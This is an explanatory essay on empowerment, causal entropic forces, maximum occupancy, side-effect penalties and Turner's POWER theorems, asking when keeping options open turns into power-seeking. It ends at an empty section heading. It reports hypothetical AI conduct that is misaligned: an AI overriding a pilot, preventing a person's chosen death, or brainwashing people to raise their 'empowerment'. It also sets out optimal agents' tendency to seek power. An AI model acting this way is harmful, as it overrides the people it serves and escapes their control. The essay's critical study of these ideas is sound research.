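# Empowerment, information gain and power-seeking: when does keeping options open become a goal?

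## What empowerment measures

Empowerment is an information-theoretic measure of how much an agent's actions can influence what its own sensors later register. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) proposed it as a motive for agents with no task and no external reward. An agent with this motive looks for situations where it could do many different things and detect the different results. Other researchers have proposed rewarding such agents for learning about the world instead, under names such as curiosity and information gain.

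Neither information gain nor empowerment mentions wealth, territory or authority over others. But wealth is a very good way to keep options open, and Klyubin and colleagues listed money, status and control among the examples that led them to the idea of empowerment. Whether an agent told only to learn, or only to stay flexible, could end up seeking power depends on what each objective rewards and on what counts as power. One formal measure of power, POWER, is an average, over many goals, of how well an agent could do at each from its current state. Empowerment is defined without goals, using only actions and sensor readings.

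### From actions to bits

In this literature, an agent is anything that acts on an environment and receives observations, meaning sensor readings, in return. Its actions change the environment, and its next action may depend on the latest reading. Klyubin and colleagues treated one stretch of this loop as a communication channel. The action is the signal sent, the later reading is the signal received, and everything in between (the robot's motors, the floor, a gust of wind) is the channel. If someone who saw only the reading could work out which action the agent took, then the action made a difference that the agent can perceive.

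Information theory puts numbers on this. The entropy of a variable, written H, is the average uncertainty about its value before anyone looks: H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), in bits. A fair coin has 1 bit of entropy, a variable with eight equally likely values has log₂ 8 = 3 bits, and a variable whose value is certain has none. Conditional entropy, H(O | A), is the average uncertainty about the observation O that remains for someone who already knows the action A. Subtracting it from the full uncertainty gives the mutual information, the number of bits that one variable tells about the other on average:

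I(A; O) = H(O) − H(O | A)

Mutual information is symmetrical, so it doesn't show which variable influences the other. A man who opens his umbrella whenever it rains creates high mutual information between umbrella and weather without affecting the weather. The remedy is to choose actions independently of whatever normally prompts them, calculate the mutual information for every probability distribution over them, and take the maximum, which is called the channel capacity. This capacity depends only on how sensor readings respond to actions, so it stays the same however often the agent uses each action.

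Empowerment is the capacity of the channel that runs from actions to observations. For an agent in state s that looks n steps ahead,

E(s) = max I(A₁, …, Aₙ ; Oₙ | s), over all distributions p(a₁, …, aₙ)

where A₁ to Aₙ are the next n actions and Oₙ is the reading that follows the last of them. When nothing in the environment happens by chance, the formula becomes very simple. Each action sequence then has exactly one outcome, so H(O | A) is zero and only H(O) remains, which is largest when all the reachable readings are equally likely. As Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, show, the result is the logarithm of the number of different readings the agent can bring about.

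For example, an agent might be in a corridor of five cells with a wall at each end. It can move left, stay, or move right, and its sensor reports which cell it is in. Moves never fail, except that a move into a wall leaves the agent where it was. From the centre, the agent can reach any of three cells in one step, so its one-step empowerment is log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits. It can reach all five in two steps, so its two-step empowerment is log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. From an end cell, it can reach only two cells in one step and three in two, so the values are 1 and 1.58 bits. *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours* (Capdepuy, 2010) works through a similar corridor with three cells.

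| Steps ahead | Cell 1 (wall) | Cell 2 | Cell 3 (centre) | Cell 4 | Cell 5 (wall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.58 | 2 | 2.32 | 2 | 1.58 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.32 | 2.32 | 2.32 | 2 |
| 4 | 2.32 | 2.32 | 2.32 | 2.32 | 2.32 |

The maximum in the definition matters even in this tiny world. Against the left wall, "left" and "stay" have the same result. If the agent picked its three actions equally often, it would end up at the wall two times in three, and the uncertainty about its position would be 0.92 bits. Picking "right" half the time makes the two results equally likely and yields the full 1 bit. Adding actions that duplicate existing ones therefore doesn't increase empowerment.

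The maximising distribution is used to score a state, and the agent need not act on it. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, compare the calculation to removing the agent's controller and studying the "empty shell" of a body that remains. An empowerment-driven agent moves towards states with high scores. If it starts against the left wall of the corridor with a horizon of two steps, its score rises from 1.58 bits to 2 and then to 2.32 at the centre. It stops there because every move would lower the score. Capdepuy expects an agent in a maze to do the same: move to a highly empowered position and stay there, without using the influence it has.

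Some recent work uses the word for the information that one particular agent sends. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) allows this use, since its maximum can be taken over a set containing a single agent. *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (Lucas and Precup, 2026) calculates this quantity for the policies of a model with two states and two actions. In this sense, the agent that stays at the centre of the corridor has no empowerment, because its one fixed action carries no information. The highest-scoring policy in Lucas and Precup's model chooses at random, with even odds in one state and odds of one to two in the other. So an "empowerment-maximising" agent may stay still or keep acting at random, depending on which quantity it maximises. Without qualification, empowerment means the capacity.

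### Influence that fails or goes unseen

Suppose an agent has a two-way switch and can see the lamp it controls. If the switch always works, the agent's empowerment is 1 bit. If instead the lamp ends up in the opposite state to the one the agent chose in one press out of ten, empowerment falls to 0.53 bits. With both switch positions equally likely, the lamp is still on half the time, so H(O) is still 1 bit. But someone who knows the position of the switch now has a 10% chance of being wrong about the lamp, so H(O | A) = −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 = 0.47 bits, and empowerment is the difference between the two. In Capdepuy's version of the example, the error rate is one in four and empowerment is only 0.19 bits. At an error rate of one in two, it is zero. At 100% it is 1 bit again, because the agent can perfectly control a lamp that always does the opposite.

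When actions have random effects, empowerment also can't be found by counting outcomes, so the maximum has to be computed. The standard method, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, starts with all action sequences equally likely. It measures how much the sensor readings from each sequence differ from the average over all sequences, shifts probability towards the sequences that differ most, and repeats until the value settles.

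Empowerment depends on the agent's sensor as well as its actions. Suppose the position sensor in the corridor example is replaced with one that registers only whether the agent is in an end cell. After one step from the centre the reading is always "no", so the centre scores 0 bits. Every other cell scores 1 bit, because from each of them the agent can choose between a "yes" and a "no". The centre now ranks last, although the corridor and the agent's movements have not changed.

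Klyubin and colleagues ran a richer version of this comparison on an infinite grid containing a single box. The agent could move in four directions or stay put, and they calculated its empowerment five steps ahead. With no box, the agent can reach 61 cells, which gives 5.93 bits wherever it starts. A box that cannot move blocks some routes and lowers the value near it, to 5.86 bits at the lowest. A box that the agent can both push and see raises the value to as much as 7.79 bits, or about 220 distinguishable combinations of agent and box position. When the agent could still push the box but no longer sense it, the value returned to 5.93 bits everywhere, because moving the box no longer added to empowerment.

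Capdepuy proves the general rule behind these cases, that the capacity from actions to sensor readings can never exceed either the capacity from actions to the environment or the capacity from the environment to the sensors. Empowerment can be zero even when both of those capacities are high. An agent that can see but can act only by emitting sound has no empowerment, because nothing it does affects anything it perceives. This is awkward for the question of power, because an agent that maximises empowerment is indifferent to any effect its sensors will never pick up, harmful or not, but gains from bringing more of the world within reach of both its actions and its sensors.

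### How far ahead to look

The definition leaves the horizon n open, and the table for the corridor shows that the scores depend on it. One step ahead, the three inner cells tie. Four steps ahead, every cell ties because the agent can get anywhere from anywhere. Only a horizon in between gives the centre the single highest score. Salge and colleagues call the long-horizon case the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", in which an agent that can reach everything has no reason to prefer one place to another. In the ten-by-ten maze that Klyubin and colleagues used, scores range from 1 to 2.32 bits for one step ahead and from 4.50 to 6.41 bits for ten steps ahead. The maximum for a hundred cells is 6.64 bits, which every cell would reach with enough steps.

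A short horizon has the opposite problem. On the grid with the pushable box, any cell more than five steps from the box scores as if the box did not exist. A resource that becomes useful only after long preparation therefore adds nothing to the score of an agent with a short horizon, so the agent may never acquire it. Salge and colleagues had no general rule for choosing the horizon n, and said that the right levels of power and sensor resolution still needed research.

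Empowerment is also hard to compute over many steps. With five actions there are 5ⁿ sequences of n steps, nearly ten million for ten steps, and each takes more computation to evaluate when outcomes are random. Salge and colleagues report one workaround, "impoverished" empowerment, which keeps only the few short sequences that contribute most to the score and then builds longer ones from their endpoints.

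The number of actions and the time of the reading are also separate choices, which Capdepuy calls the source horizon and the destination horizon. For example, if an agent presses the button to call a lift and the reading comes one step later, nothing has changed and the button appears useless, but if the reading comes twenty steps later, the lift is there.

### Fixed plans and responsive ones

The 2005 definition is open-loop, meaning that the agent commits to all n actions before it takes the first one. If nothing happens by chance, the agent loses nothing by committing early, since it can foresee every reading from a known starting point. When chance is involved, it can lose a lot. *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (2026) has an example in which a short route leads to two passages and an obstacle blocks one of them. If either passage is equally likely to be blocked, the plans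 "enter, then left" and "enter, then right" each fail half the time. The plan "enter, then take whichever is open" never fails. It is a closed-loop plan, in which later actions respond to earlier observations.

In a variant of the lamp example, an indicator shows red or green at random after the agent's first step. If it shows red, the lamp lights when the switch is up, and if it shows green, the lamp lights when the switch is down. An agent that must choose the switch position before seeing the indicator will get a lit lamp half the time whatever it chooses, so its actions carry no information about the lamp and its empowerment is 0 bits. An agent that sees the indicator first can choose whether the lamp is on or off, so its empowerment is 1 bit.

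Measuring closed-loop influence takes more care, because the umbrella problem returns. Once actions may respond to observations, mutual information between the two sequences includes the effect of the observations on the actions. An agent that watches a coin land and then raises its left hand for heads and its right hand for tails shares 1 bit with the coin, and has done nothing to it. Capdepuy therefore replaced mutual information with directed information, a quantity that the information theorist James Massey introduced in 1990. It goes through the sequence one reading at a time and adds up how much the actions so far tell about the next reading, beyond what the earlier readings already told:

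I(A₁…Aₙ → O₁…Oₙ) = Σᵢ I(A₁…Aᵢ ; Oᵢ | O₁…Oᵢ₋₁)

The coin-watching agent scores zero on this sum because nothing it did before the toss was related to the result. Its 1 bit is directed information from observations to actions, which Abel and colleagues call plasticity. The directed information in the two directions always adds up to the mutual information between the sequences. Closed-loop empowerment is the largest directed information from actions to observations that any agent could achieve, including agents that respond to what they see. Abel and colleagues extend this definition to actions and observations from any two stretches of time.

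They also state that the closed-loop formula returns the 2005 measure when the agents are limited to fixed sequences. This is not quite right for horizons longer than one step, because the formula sums over every reading along the way and the 2005 measure uses only the last. Two steps from the centre of the corridor, the agent has five possible endpoints but nine possible routes, so counting routes gives 3.17 bits and counting endpoints gives 2.32. Anyone comparing published values needs to check which measure each paper used.

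How much the open-loop simplification distorts results in practice is less settled. Salge and colleagues guessed in 2013 that it would make little difference in most scenarios while saving a great deal of computation. Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016), in *Variational Intrinsic Control*, built a grid world where it matters a lot. A narrow corridor opens onto a square whose cells alternate like a chessboard. On one colour only left and right are safe, on the other only up and down, and a wrong move sends the agent to a trap from which it rarely escapes. Even a correct move sometimes fails, so an agent that acts without looking soon loses track of which colour it is on. Gregor and colleagues calculated the exact open-loop empowerment for sequences of one to six actions. In the square it was low and fell as the sequences got longer, so an agent that followed it would stay in the corridor.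 When they trained policies that could respond to the current state, the agent learned to travel safely to many places in the square.

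## The view that open options are a good aim in themselves

Klyubin and colleagues proposed empowerment in 2005 as a stand-in for survival. An animal's evolutionary success depends on whether it lives and breeds, but that result comes too late to help it choose between two paths today. They hypothesised that there is "a local and universal utility function which may help individuals survive". Local means the animal can follow it without a long history or full knowledge of the world, and universal means the same formula fits every species. They suggested that such a motive would also speed up evolution by smoothing the fitness landscape, so that slightly better behaviour brings a slight gain instead of none.

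Homeostasis, which keeps body temperature, sugar and acidity within bounds, comes close to this. It gives an organism a signal to follow at every moment, but each species needs its own list of variables to regulate, whereas empowerment needs no such list. Klyubin and colleagues compared empowerment to mobility in the board game Othello, which is the number of moves open to a player. All else being equal, mobility is worth keeping high.

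The argument that empowerment tracks survival relies on the fact that a dead agent has no options. Once a predator has eaten the agent, all its actions have the same effect, so its empowerment is zero. Suppose an agent can reach ten outcomes, and a predator moves in so that eight of them now end in death. Those eight now count as one outcome, which leaves three in total, and the score falls from log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits to log₂ 3 = 1.58. An agent that maximises empowerment would therefore keep away from predators without any instruction to value its life. However, because death still counts as one distinguishable outcome, a cliff edge that blocks no other outcome raises the score.

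The 2005 paper did not test the survival claim, since its grid and maze contained no predator and no population evolved in them. The claim is also modest, because the paper's slogan is "everything else being equal, keep your options open." On that reading, an agent uses empowerment to choose an action only when it has no other basis for choosing, and open options are good because they help with something else.

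In *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior*, Moreno-Bote, Haefner and colleagues (2026) treat the widest possible variety of future actions and states as an animal's single permanent objective, and food and water as means to it. An animal drinks so that it can go on moving, and thirst is a temporary drive that serves this end. They argue that if an animal has many goals, something must decide which is active, and if that something is another goal, something must decide when that goal is active, and so on. Any single permanent objective would end this regress, and they mention survival as another candidate. The regress is therefore a reason to have one final aim, but it doesn't show that the aim should be variety.

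### Cannell's case for empowering people

Jacob Cannell applied the idea to artificial intelligence in 2022, in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. He starts from instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals will pursue some of the same intermediate ones. Knowledge, wealth, health and influence help with nearly any goal, and he treats empowerment as the measure of all of them. He argues that over a long enough period, the plan that maximises a person's empowerment is the same as the plan that best serves that person's values, whatever they are. He calls empowerment "the proxy whose trajectories converge to those of most all reasonable utility functions".

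If Cannell is right, a safe AI would not need a detailed model of human values and could simply empower people. On his account, an AI that maximises its own empowerment is dangerous, and a safe one differs mainly in whose empowerment it maximises. He also argues that human values are complicated and drift over time, so any error in a model of them compounds. An AI that accounts for this would spread its beliefs over many possible future values, and keeping options open suits most of them. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) turns a related idea into an algorithm that trains an assistant to increase the influence of a human's actions on the future.

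In the comments, Cannell writes the convergence as a limit. Let V be the person's true values, P a measure of power, wₜ the state of the world at time t, and β a discount factor that sets how much less each later step counts. As β approaches 1, the plan that maximises Σ βᵗP(wₜ) approaches the plan that maximises Σ βᵗV(wₜ). The weak point is what P measures. The theorems behind the thesis concern the ability to reach goals, which the definition of empowerment leaves out. The limit does not establish whether empowerment can be used as a measure of that ability.

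### Replies to Cannell

Charlie Steiner replied that people want power in order to use it. An AI that maximises only a person's empowerment would oppose most uses, because using power tends to spend it. It could increase empowerment further by remaking the person into someone who wants nothing but power. Steiner compared changing values to water running downhill, objected that too many rivers lead to the ocean, and wrote that "Being in the ocean means forgetting where you started." The AI would produce the same result whether it began with an ordinary human or a sadist.

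Cannell conceded part of this. Empowerment always favours saving over spending, so he would use it only for long-term values and have the AI learn short-term ones directly, which explains the "almost" in his title. He denied that the AI would rewrite anyone's goals, arguing that it has to preserve a person's identity for that person's empowerment to mean anything. Steiner answered that the AI would then treat identity only as a constraint and look for the most power-hungry person who still passes as the original.

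Another commenter compared two cases. In one, an AI spends Monday gathering resources and gives them to a person on Tuesday. In the other, it spends Monday brainwashing the person to be more power-hungry, so that the person gathers more resources from Tuesday on. The person gains influence either way, and the commenter could not see how the formula would distinguish the two cases. Cannell answered that a superhuman AI could make someone rich more effectively than a brainwashed human could make himself rich. This answer concerns only efficiency, so the formula would recommend brainwashing if it took less time and effort.

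Several replies concerned decisions that deliberately close options. One commenter mentioned tourists who take a submarine trip and protesters who have themselves tied to a tree, and also cited *Assistance via Empowerment* (2020), in which a co-pilot program helped people land a spacecraft in a video game. When the program gave too much weight to the pilot's empowerment, it overrode the pilot and hovered, because a craft near the ground can do less than one in the air. Cannell thought the game was too short, and that landing would be the empowering choice if fuel were limited and the pilot had years of life on the surface afterwards. The commenter replied that the result then depends entirely on the choice of horizon, since a short one makes the program hover and a long one makes it hoard money forever.

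The commenter JenniferRM asked what such an AI would do if, after centuries of a full life, she decided to die. Cannell accepted that it would try to stop her, and argued that any fully successful alignment method would too. He gave the example of a happy man who becomes suicidal because of a brain tumour, and whose earlier self would have wanted the tumour removed. Another commenter pointed out that several countries permit euthanasia. The tumour case shows that some wishes to die are mistakes by the person's own standards, but not that JenniferRM's would be.

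The most mathematical objection is a thought experiment in which a person types on a keyboard connected to a machine that encrypts every keystroke and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. Each sequence of keys leads to a different universe, so the channel from the person's actions to the world has enormous capacity. But capacity only measures how much difference actions make, and the person can't choose an outcome on purpose without knowing which keys lead where. Cannell accepted elsewhere in the discussion that a realistic measure would have to depend on what the agent is able to plan. That would answer the objection, but the measure would then also depend on the agent's knowledge and reasoning ability, not just its actions and sensors.

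### A fork that separates the measures

"Many options" can mean many places to end up or many things to do along the way. A small example shows the difference. An agent stands at a junction. The left passage leads to a hall with four doors, each opening onto a dead end. The agent must go through one of them at its next step and then stay there. The right passage leads to a pair of connected rooms, where the agent can stay or move to the other room at every step. Neither passage leads back. Nothing happens by chance, and the agent senses exactly where it is. Each measure scores the hall and the first room over the next T steps.

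Empowerment in the 2005 sense looks only at the last reading. On the left there are four possible endpoints, or 2 bits. On the right the agent ends up in one of two rooms however long it has, which is 1 bit. So endpoint empowerment prefers the four dead ends. Counting whole paths reverses this. The left still has four paths, but the right has 2ᵀ, or T bits, and it wins once T exceeds 2. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the name trajectory empowerment for the version that includes the states along the way:

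max I(A₁, …, A_T ; S₁, …, S_T | s)

Abel and colleagues' closed-loop measure, which uses directed information, also counts every reading, so it gives T bits on the right too.

*Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation* (Tiomkin, Salge and Polani, 2025) proposes a different closed-loop measure. Process empowerment measures the influence that comes from choosing between whole policies instead of fixed sequences of actions. It rewards control that survives disturbances, and it differs most from open-loop empowerment where noise can push an agent into something irreversible. Tiomkin, Salge and Polani show that the two are equal when nothing happens by chance. On the fork, process empowerment is therefore 2 bits on the left and 1 bit on the right, so it favours going left, while the other closed-loop measure favours going right.

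**Causal entropic forces.** Alexander Wissner-Gross and Cameron Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, worked with the language of physics. They imagined a force that pushes a system towards states from which its future could unfold in more ways:

F(X) = T_c ∇S_c(X, τ), where S_c(X, τ) = −k Σ P(path | X) ln P(path | X)

Here X is the present state, the sum is over all paths the system could follow in the next τ units of time, k is a constant, and T_c sets the strength of the force. If the agent moves at random on the fork, the paths on the right have T bits of entropy, and the force pushes right when T exceeds 2.

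This formula contains no channel from actions to outcomes, so it also rewards variety the agent can't control. A dead end with a lamp that flickers at random would gain 1 bit per step. *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues, 2023) describes a "kicked" version that removes this reward. The agent chooses one action, and the score is the information that this action carries about the whole path that follows. On the fork, an agent maximizing this score goes left again, because one choice between two actions can never carry more than 1 bit.

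They treat the kicked version and ordinary empowerment as special cases of a single formula, whose parameters are how long the agent acts, how long it waits, and which later states count. They show that when actions are weak, the score depends on how strongly the system amplifies a small push. For example, a light touch on a pole balanced upright soon changes its position by a large amount.

**The maximum occupancy principle.** Moreno-Bote and colleagues add up randomness along the way. For a policy π, the value of a state is

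V(s) = Σ γᵗ E[ H(π(·|sₜ)) + α H(p(·|sₜ, aₜ)) ]

The first entropy measures how varied the agent's own actions are, and the second measures how unpredictable the next state is. The discount γ and the weight α are free choices. In the hall the agent earns 2 bits for its one choice and then nothing, because a dead end allows only one action. In the rooms it earns 1 bit per step. With no time limit, the discounted total for the rooms is 1/(1 − γ) bits, which is more than the hall's 2 bits whenever γ is above one half.

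An agent that follows this principle also keeps using its options, whereas an empowerment maximiser moves to a position with high empowerment and stops. It will act predictably for a while if this leads to more variety later, such as by heading straight for food. But the action term rewards variety whether or not the actions have any effect. Two useless buttons in a dead end would add 1 bit of reward per step, as much as the pair of rooms, although they would provide zero empowerment. If α is positive, the flickering lamp also adds reward.

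Sums like this are much easier to compute because they follow the Bellman recursion of reinforcement learning, in which the value of a state equals its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) uses this recursion for maximum occupancy. For empowerment, it has to list every action sequence from every state, because the scores of separate steps do not add up to the score of the whole sequence. In the pair of rooms, for example, endpoint empowerment is 1 bit for one step and still 1 bit for two.

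Leibfried, Pascual-Díaz and Grau-Moya (2019), in *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment*, restore the recursion by summing one-step empowerment. They say this preserves the original intuition, since states with many reachable successors still score high. On the fork, however, this sum gives T 2 bits and reverses the original ranking.

Adding up single steps can also miss influence that actions have only in combination. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* has an example with two actions, each 0 or 1. The reading is always 0 after the first action. After the second, it is 1 if the two actions differed and 0 if they matched. When the agent picks both at random, neither action alone gives any information about the reading that follows it, so the sum is 0 bits. Together they determine the final reading, so their combined influence is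 1 bit.

**Skill discovery.** Variational Intrinsic Control, the method of Gregor and colleagues, replaces the sequence of actions with a skill Z, a whole policy with its own rule for when to stop, and maximises I(Z ; S_f | s), where S_f is the state in which the skill ends. Benjamin Eysenbach and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity Is All You Need*, maximise

I(S ; Z) + H(A | S, Z)

so that every state along the way should give away which skill the agent is using, while the actions stay as random as this allows. Both methods reward a repertoire of skills with distinguishable results. Unlike empowerment, which takes the agent's possible actions as given, they change the skills themselves during training. A fixed list of skills also caps the score, so sixteen equally likely skills can never give more than 4 bits of information. On the fork both go left. A glimpse of one of two rooms can distinguish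 only two skills, while four dead ends can distinguish four.

The measure can give very different results for skills and single actions. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2026) scores skills, and compares its method with others that score only the next action, by how much information it gives about the state at a random later time. Suppose the agent in the pair of rooms moves at random after that action, and the later time is the next step with probability 0.1. From the second step on, the agent is equally likely to be in either room, so the next action gives only 0.007 bits of information about its room at the later time. The choice between the skills "settle in this room" and "settle in the other" gives one bit.

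### Protecting the options that already exist

Two further measures came from research on side effects, where the worry is that an AI doing a task will break things its instructions did not mention. Both subtract a penalty from the task reward.

Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability in 2018. The penalty compares the current state s with a baseline s′, the state that the world would be in if the agent had done nothing:

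d(s ; s′) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max( R(s′ ; x) − R(s ; x), 0 )

R(s ; x) measures how easily the agent can get from s to x, on a scale from 0 (never) to 1 (immediately), and |S| is the number of states. Ignoring delay, an agent that waits at the junction can still reach all eight places in the example, so the penalty is 0. Going left makes the junction and the two rooms unreachable, so the penalty is 3/8. Going right makes the junction, the hall and the dead ends unreachable, so the penalty is 6/8. The agent therefore prefers waiting to going left, and going left to going right.

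Attainable utility preservation, which Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli set out in *Conservative Agency*, uses goals instead of states. Apart from a scaling factor, the agent's reward is

R(s, a) − λ Σᵢ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, wait) |

where Qᵢ is the best result that the agent could still get on an auxiliary goal i after taking the action, and λ sets the size of the penalty. If the auxiliary goals are to reach each of the eight places and delay costs nothing, left changes three of the values and right changes six.

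Empowerment, relative reachability and attainable utility preservation differ in how they treat an agent gaining more options. Suppose the agent finds a key that opens many new doors. Empowerment rewards picking it up. Relative reachability neither rewards nor penalises this, because it penalises only losses. Attainable utility preservation penalises it if it improves the agent's prospects on the auxiliary goals, because the penalty uses the absolute value of the change in those prospects.

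| Measure | Left: four dead ends | Right: two connected rooms | Prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoint empowerment | 2 bits | 1 bit | left |
| Process empowerment | 2 bits | 1 bit | left |
| Trajectory empowerment, directed information | 2 bits | T bits | right if T > 2 |
| Causal entropic forces | 2 bits | T bits | right if T > 2 |
| "Kicked" causal entropic forces | 2 bits | 1 bit | left |
| Maximum occupancy, undiscounted | 2 bits | T bits | right if T > 2 |
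| Sum of one-step empowerment, undiscounted | 2 bits | T bits | right if T > 2 |
| Skill discovery | 2 bits | 1 bit | left |
| Relative reachability (penalty) | 3/8 | 6/8 | left |
| Attainable utility preservation (penalty) | 3λ | 6λ | left |

Either direction can be reasonable. The dead ends are better for an agent that will later learn which place it should end up in, and the rooms are better for one that may have to carry out a particular series of moves. The aim of keeping options open doesn't determine which of these an agent should prepare for.

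### Estimating influence with a decoder

Calculating mutual information exactly requires the probability of every outcome of every action, which is rarely available outside small examples. In *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Shakir Mohamed and Danilo Rezende (2015) instead used a second program, the decoder, which sees the outcome and guesses which action led to it. The better its guesses, the more information the outcome carries about the action.

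Let a be an action (or a sequence of actions), s′ its outcome, and π(a | s) the probability with which the agent picks a in state s. Because mutual information is symmetrical, it can be written in terms of the uncertainty about the action:

I = H(A | s) − H(A | S′, s) = E[ log p(a | s′, s) − log π(a | s) ]

The difficult term is p(a | s′, s), the true probability that a was the action, given the outcome. Mohamed and Rezende put a learned guess q in its place:

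I_q = E[ log q(a | s′, s) − log π(a | s) ]

Subtracting the second line from the first cancels π and leaves

I − I_q = E[ log p(a | s′, s) − log q(a | s′, s) ]

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the guess, averaged over outcomes. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the guess is exactly right. So I_q can never exceed the true mutual information, which can never exceed empowerment. Leibfried and colleagues point out that alternating between finding the best decoder for the current π and the best π for that decoder is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which converges to the true capacity.

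We can test the bound on the lamp that ends up in the wrong state one time in ten. Its true empowerment is 0.53 bits, reached when both switch positions are equally likely. If the decoder gives probability q to the switch position that matches the lamp, the bound is 1 + 0.9 log₂ q + 0.1 log₂(1 − q).

| Decoder's confidence q | Estimated influence |
|---|---|
| 0.5 (pure guessing) | 0 bits |
| 0.7 | 0.36 bits |
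| 0.9 (correct) | 0.53 bits |
| 0.99 (overconfident) | 0.32 bits |

The switch, the lamp and the agent's choices are the same in every row. As the decoder learns, the estimate rises from 0 to 0.53 bits, although the agent gains no influence. A rising estimate during training can therefore mean either that the agent has found a more powerful position or that the decoder has improved while the agent's position stayed the same.

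This matters when the estimate also serves as the reward. *Diversity Is All You Need* rewards its agent with log q(z | s) − log p(z), the decoder's estimate of the information that the state s carries about the skill z. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) proposes a reward of the same kind to steer an agent towards states where it has a lot of control. Such a reward is low in a new place where the decoder still guesses badly, even if the agent could do a lot there. An agent that follows it may stay where its influence is small but easy to decode.

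## The view that power is the ability to reach goals

Cannell's claim that power serves nearly any goal needs a measure of power that, unlike empowerment, refers to goals. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) supplies one. It starts from the dispositional view in philosophy, which defines power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Money gives a person power in this sense because it helps with many goals, and handcuffs reduce a person's power because they make most goals harder to achieve. The paper then proves that, in certain environments, heading for the more powerful of two positions is optimal for most goals.

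The environments are Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and the next state depends only on the present state and the action. A goal is a reward function, which assigns a number to each state. An optimal policy maximizes the total discounted reward. Discounting multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where γ is a discount rate between 0 and 1.

### Options as visit distributions

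In this framework an option is a whole future, recorded as how often the agent would be in each state. For a policy π that starts in state s, the visit distribution is

f(π, s) = Σₜ γᵗ E[ e(sₜ) ]

where e(sₜ) is a list with a 1 for the state the agent occupies at time t and a 0 for every other state. Adding up these lists gives discounted visit counts. F(s) is the set of all the lists that the agent can produce from s.

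For example, in the fork with the hall and the two connected rooms, an agent in the first room has three options when γ = 0.9. It can stay there forever, which gives 10 discounted visits to that room. It can move to the second room and stay there, which gives 1 visit to the first room and 9 to the second. Or it can go back and forth, which gives 5.26 visits to the first room and 4.74 to the second. An agent in a dead end has only one option, which gives 10 visits to the dead end.

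An option's value is the sum, over all states, of its visit count times the state's reward. Going back and forth between two rooms is therefore never better than settling in the room with the higher reward. Turner and colleagues call such an option dominated and can ignore it in their results. Path-counting measures such as trajectory empowerment assign higher values when an agent can alternate. The goal "visit the first room exactly three times" also depends on being able to alternate, but no reward function on these states can express it.

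### From average value to POWER

If nobody knows which goal the agent has, a natural score for a state is the average, over many reward functions, of the best value attainable from it. Suppose the reward of each state is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. A dead end then has an average optimal value of 5 when γ = 0.9, and 50 when γ = 0.99. The figure grows without limit as γ approaches 1. It also includes the reward for the state where the agent already is, which the agent can't influence. The definition of POWER corrects both problems:

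POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[ V*(s, γ) − R(s) ]

V*(s, γ) is the value of an optimal policy for reward function R, and E averages over the chosen distribution of reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward of the present state. The weights on the remaining steps, γ, γ², γ³ and so on, add up to γ/(1 − γ), so multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ turns the total into a weighted average reward per step.

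With γ = 0.9, the dead end has an average optimal value of 5. Subtracting the present state's average reward of 0.5 and dividing by 9 gives a POWER of 1/2. An agent in the first room will settle in whichever room has the higher reward. Two random numbers between 0 and 1 are both below x with probability x², so the larger one averages 2/3. The average optimal value is therefore 0.5 + 9 × 2/3 = 6.5, and the POWER is (6.5 − 0.5)/9 = 2/3. The largest of k such numbers averages k/(k + 1), so the hall, with its four dead ends, has a POWER of 4/5.

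| Position | Places where the agent could settle | POWER |
|---|---|---|
| Dead end | 1 | 1/2 |
| First of the two rooms | 2 | 2/3 |
| Hall | 4 | 4/5 |
| Junction | 7 | 7/8 |

The first three values hold at every discount rate. The junction's value is the limit as γ approaches 1, and it counts the junction itself, where the agent can wait, along with the four dead ends and the two rooms.

Being able to visit a place is worth less than being able to stay there. Turner and colleagues give an example with two rooms, where the agent can rest in one but must leave the other as soon as it arrives. POWER in the room that allows rest is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), which falls to 7/12 as γ approaches 1, because the agent can be in the other room only every second step, even if that room has the higher reward.

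An action seeks more POWER than another if it leads, on average, to a state with at least as much POWER. Going left therefore seeks more POWER than going right, and waiting at the junction seeks more than either if the agent is far-sighted. But an optimal agent with random rewards waits there forever only one time in seven, when the junction is the best of the seven places. Otherwise it uses its options and ends up in a dead end or a room. Steiner's complaint that people want power in order to use it doesn't apply here, because the agents in these theorems have goals and give up POWER to reach them.

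POWER shares a weakness with empowerment, because both assume an agent that always finds the best policy. Some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, so by this definition anyone who can buy a ticket has the power to win. Turner and colleagues offer a variant that replaces the optimal policy with the best one the agent knows. Their example has five possible endings, two of which require one exact action out of 10 to the power 10¹⁰. With uniform rewards, an agent that knows nothing and acts at random averages 1/2. One that has found the three easy endings averages 3/4, and one that knows all five averages 5/6. The agent's power grows as it learns, although its position and environment stay the same. This variant would also handle the encrypted keyboard that was a problem for Cannell's proposal, because the typist knows no better policy than pressing keys at random.

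### Counting relabelled goals

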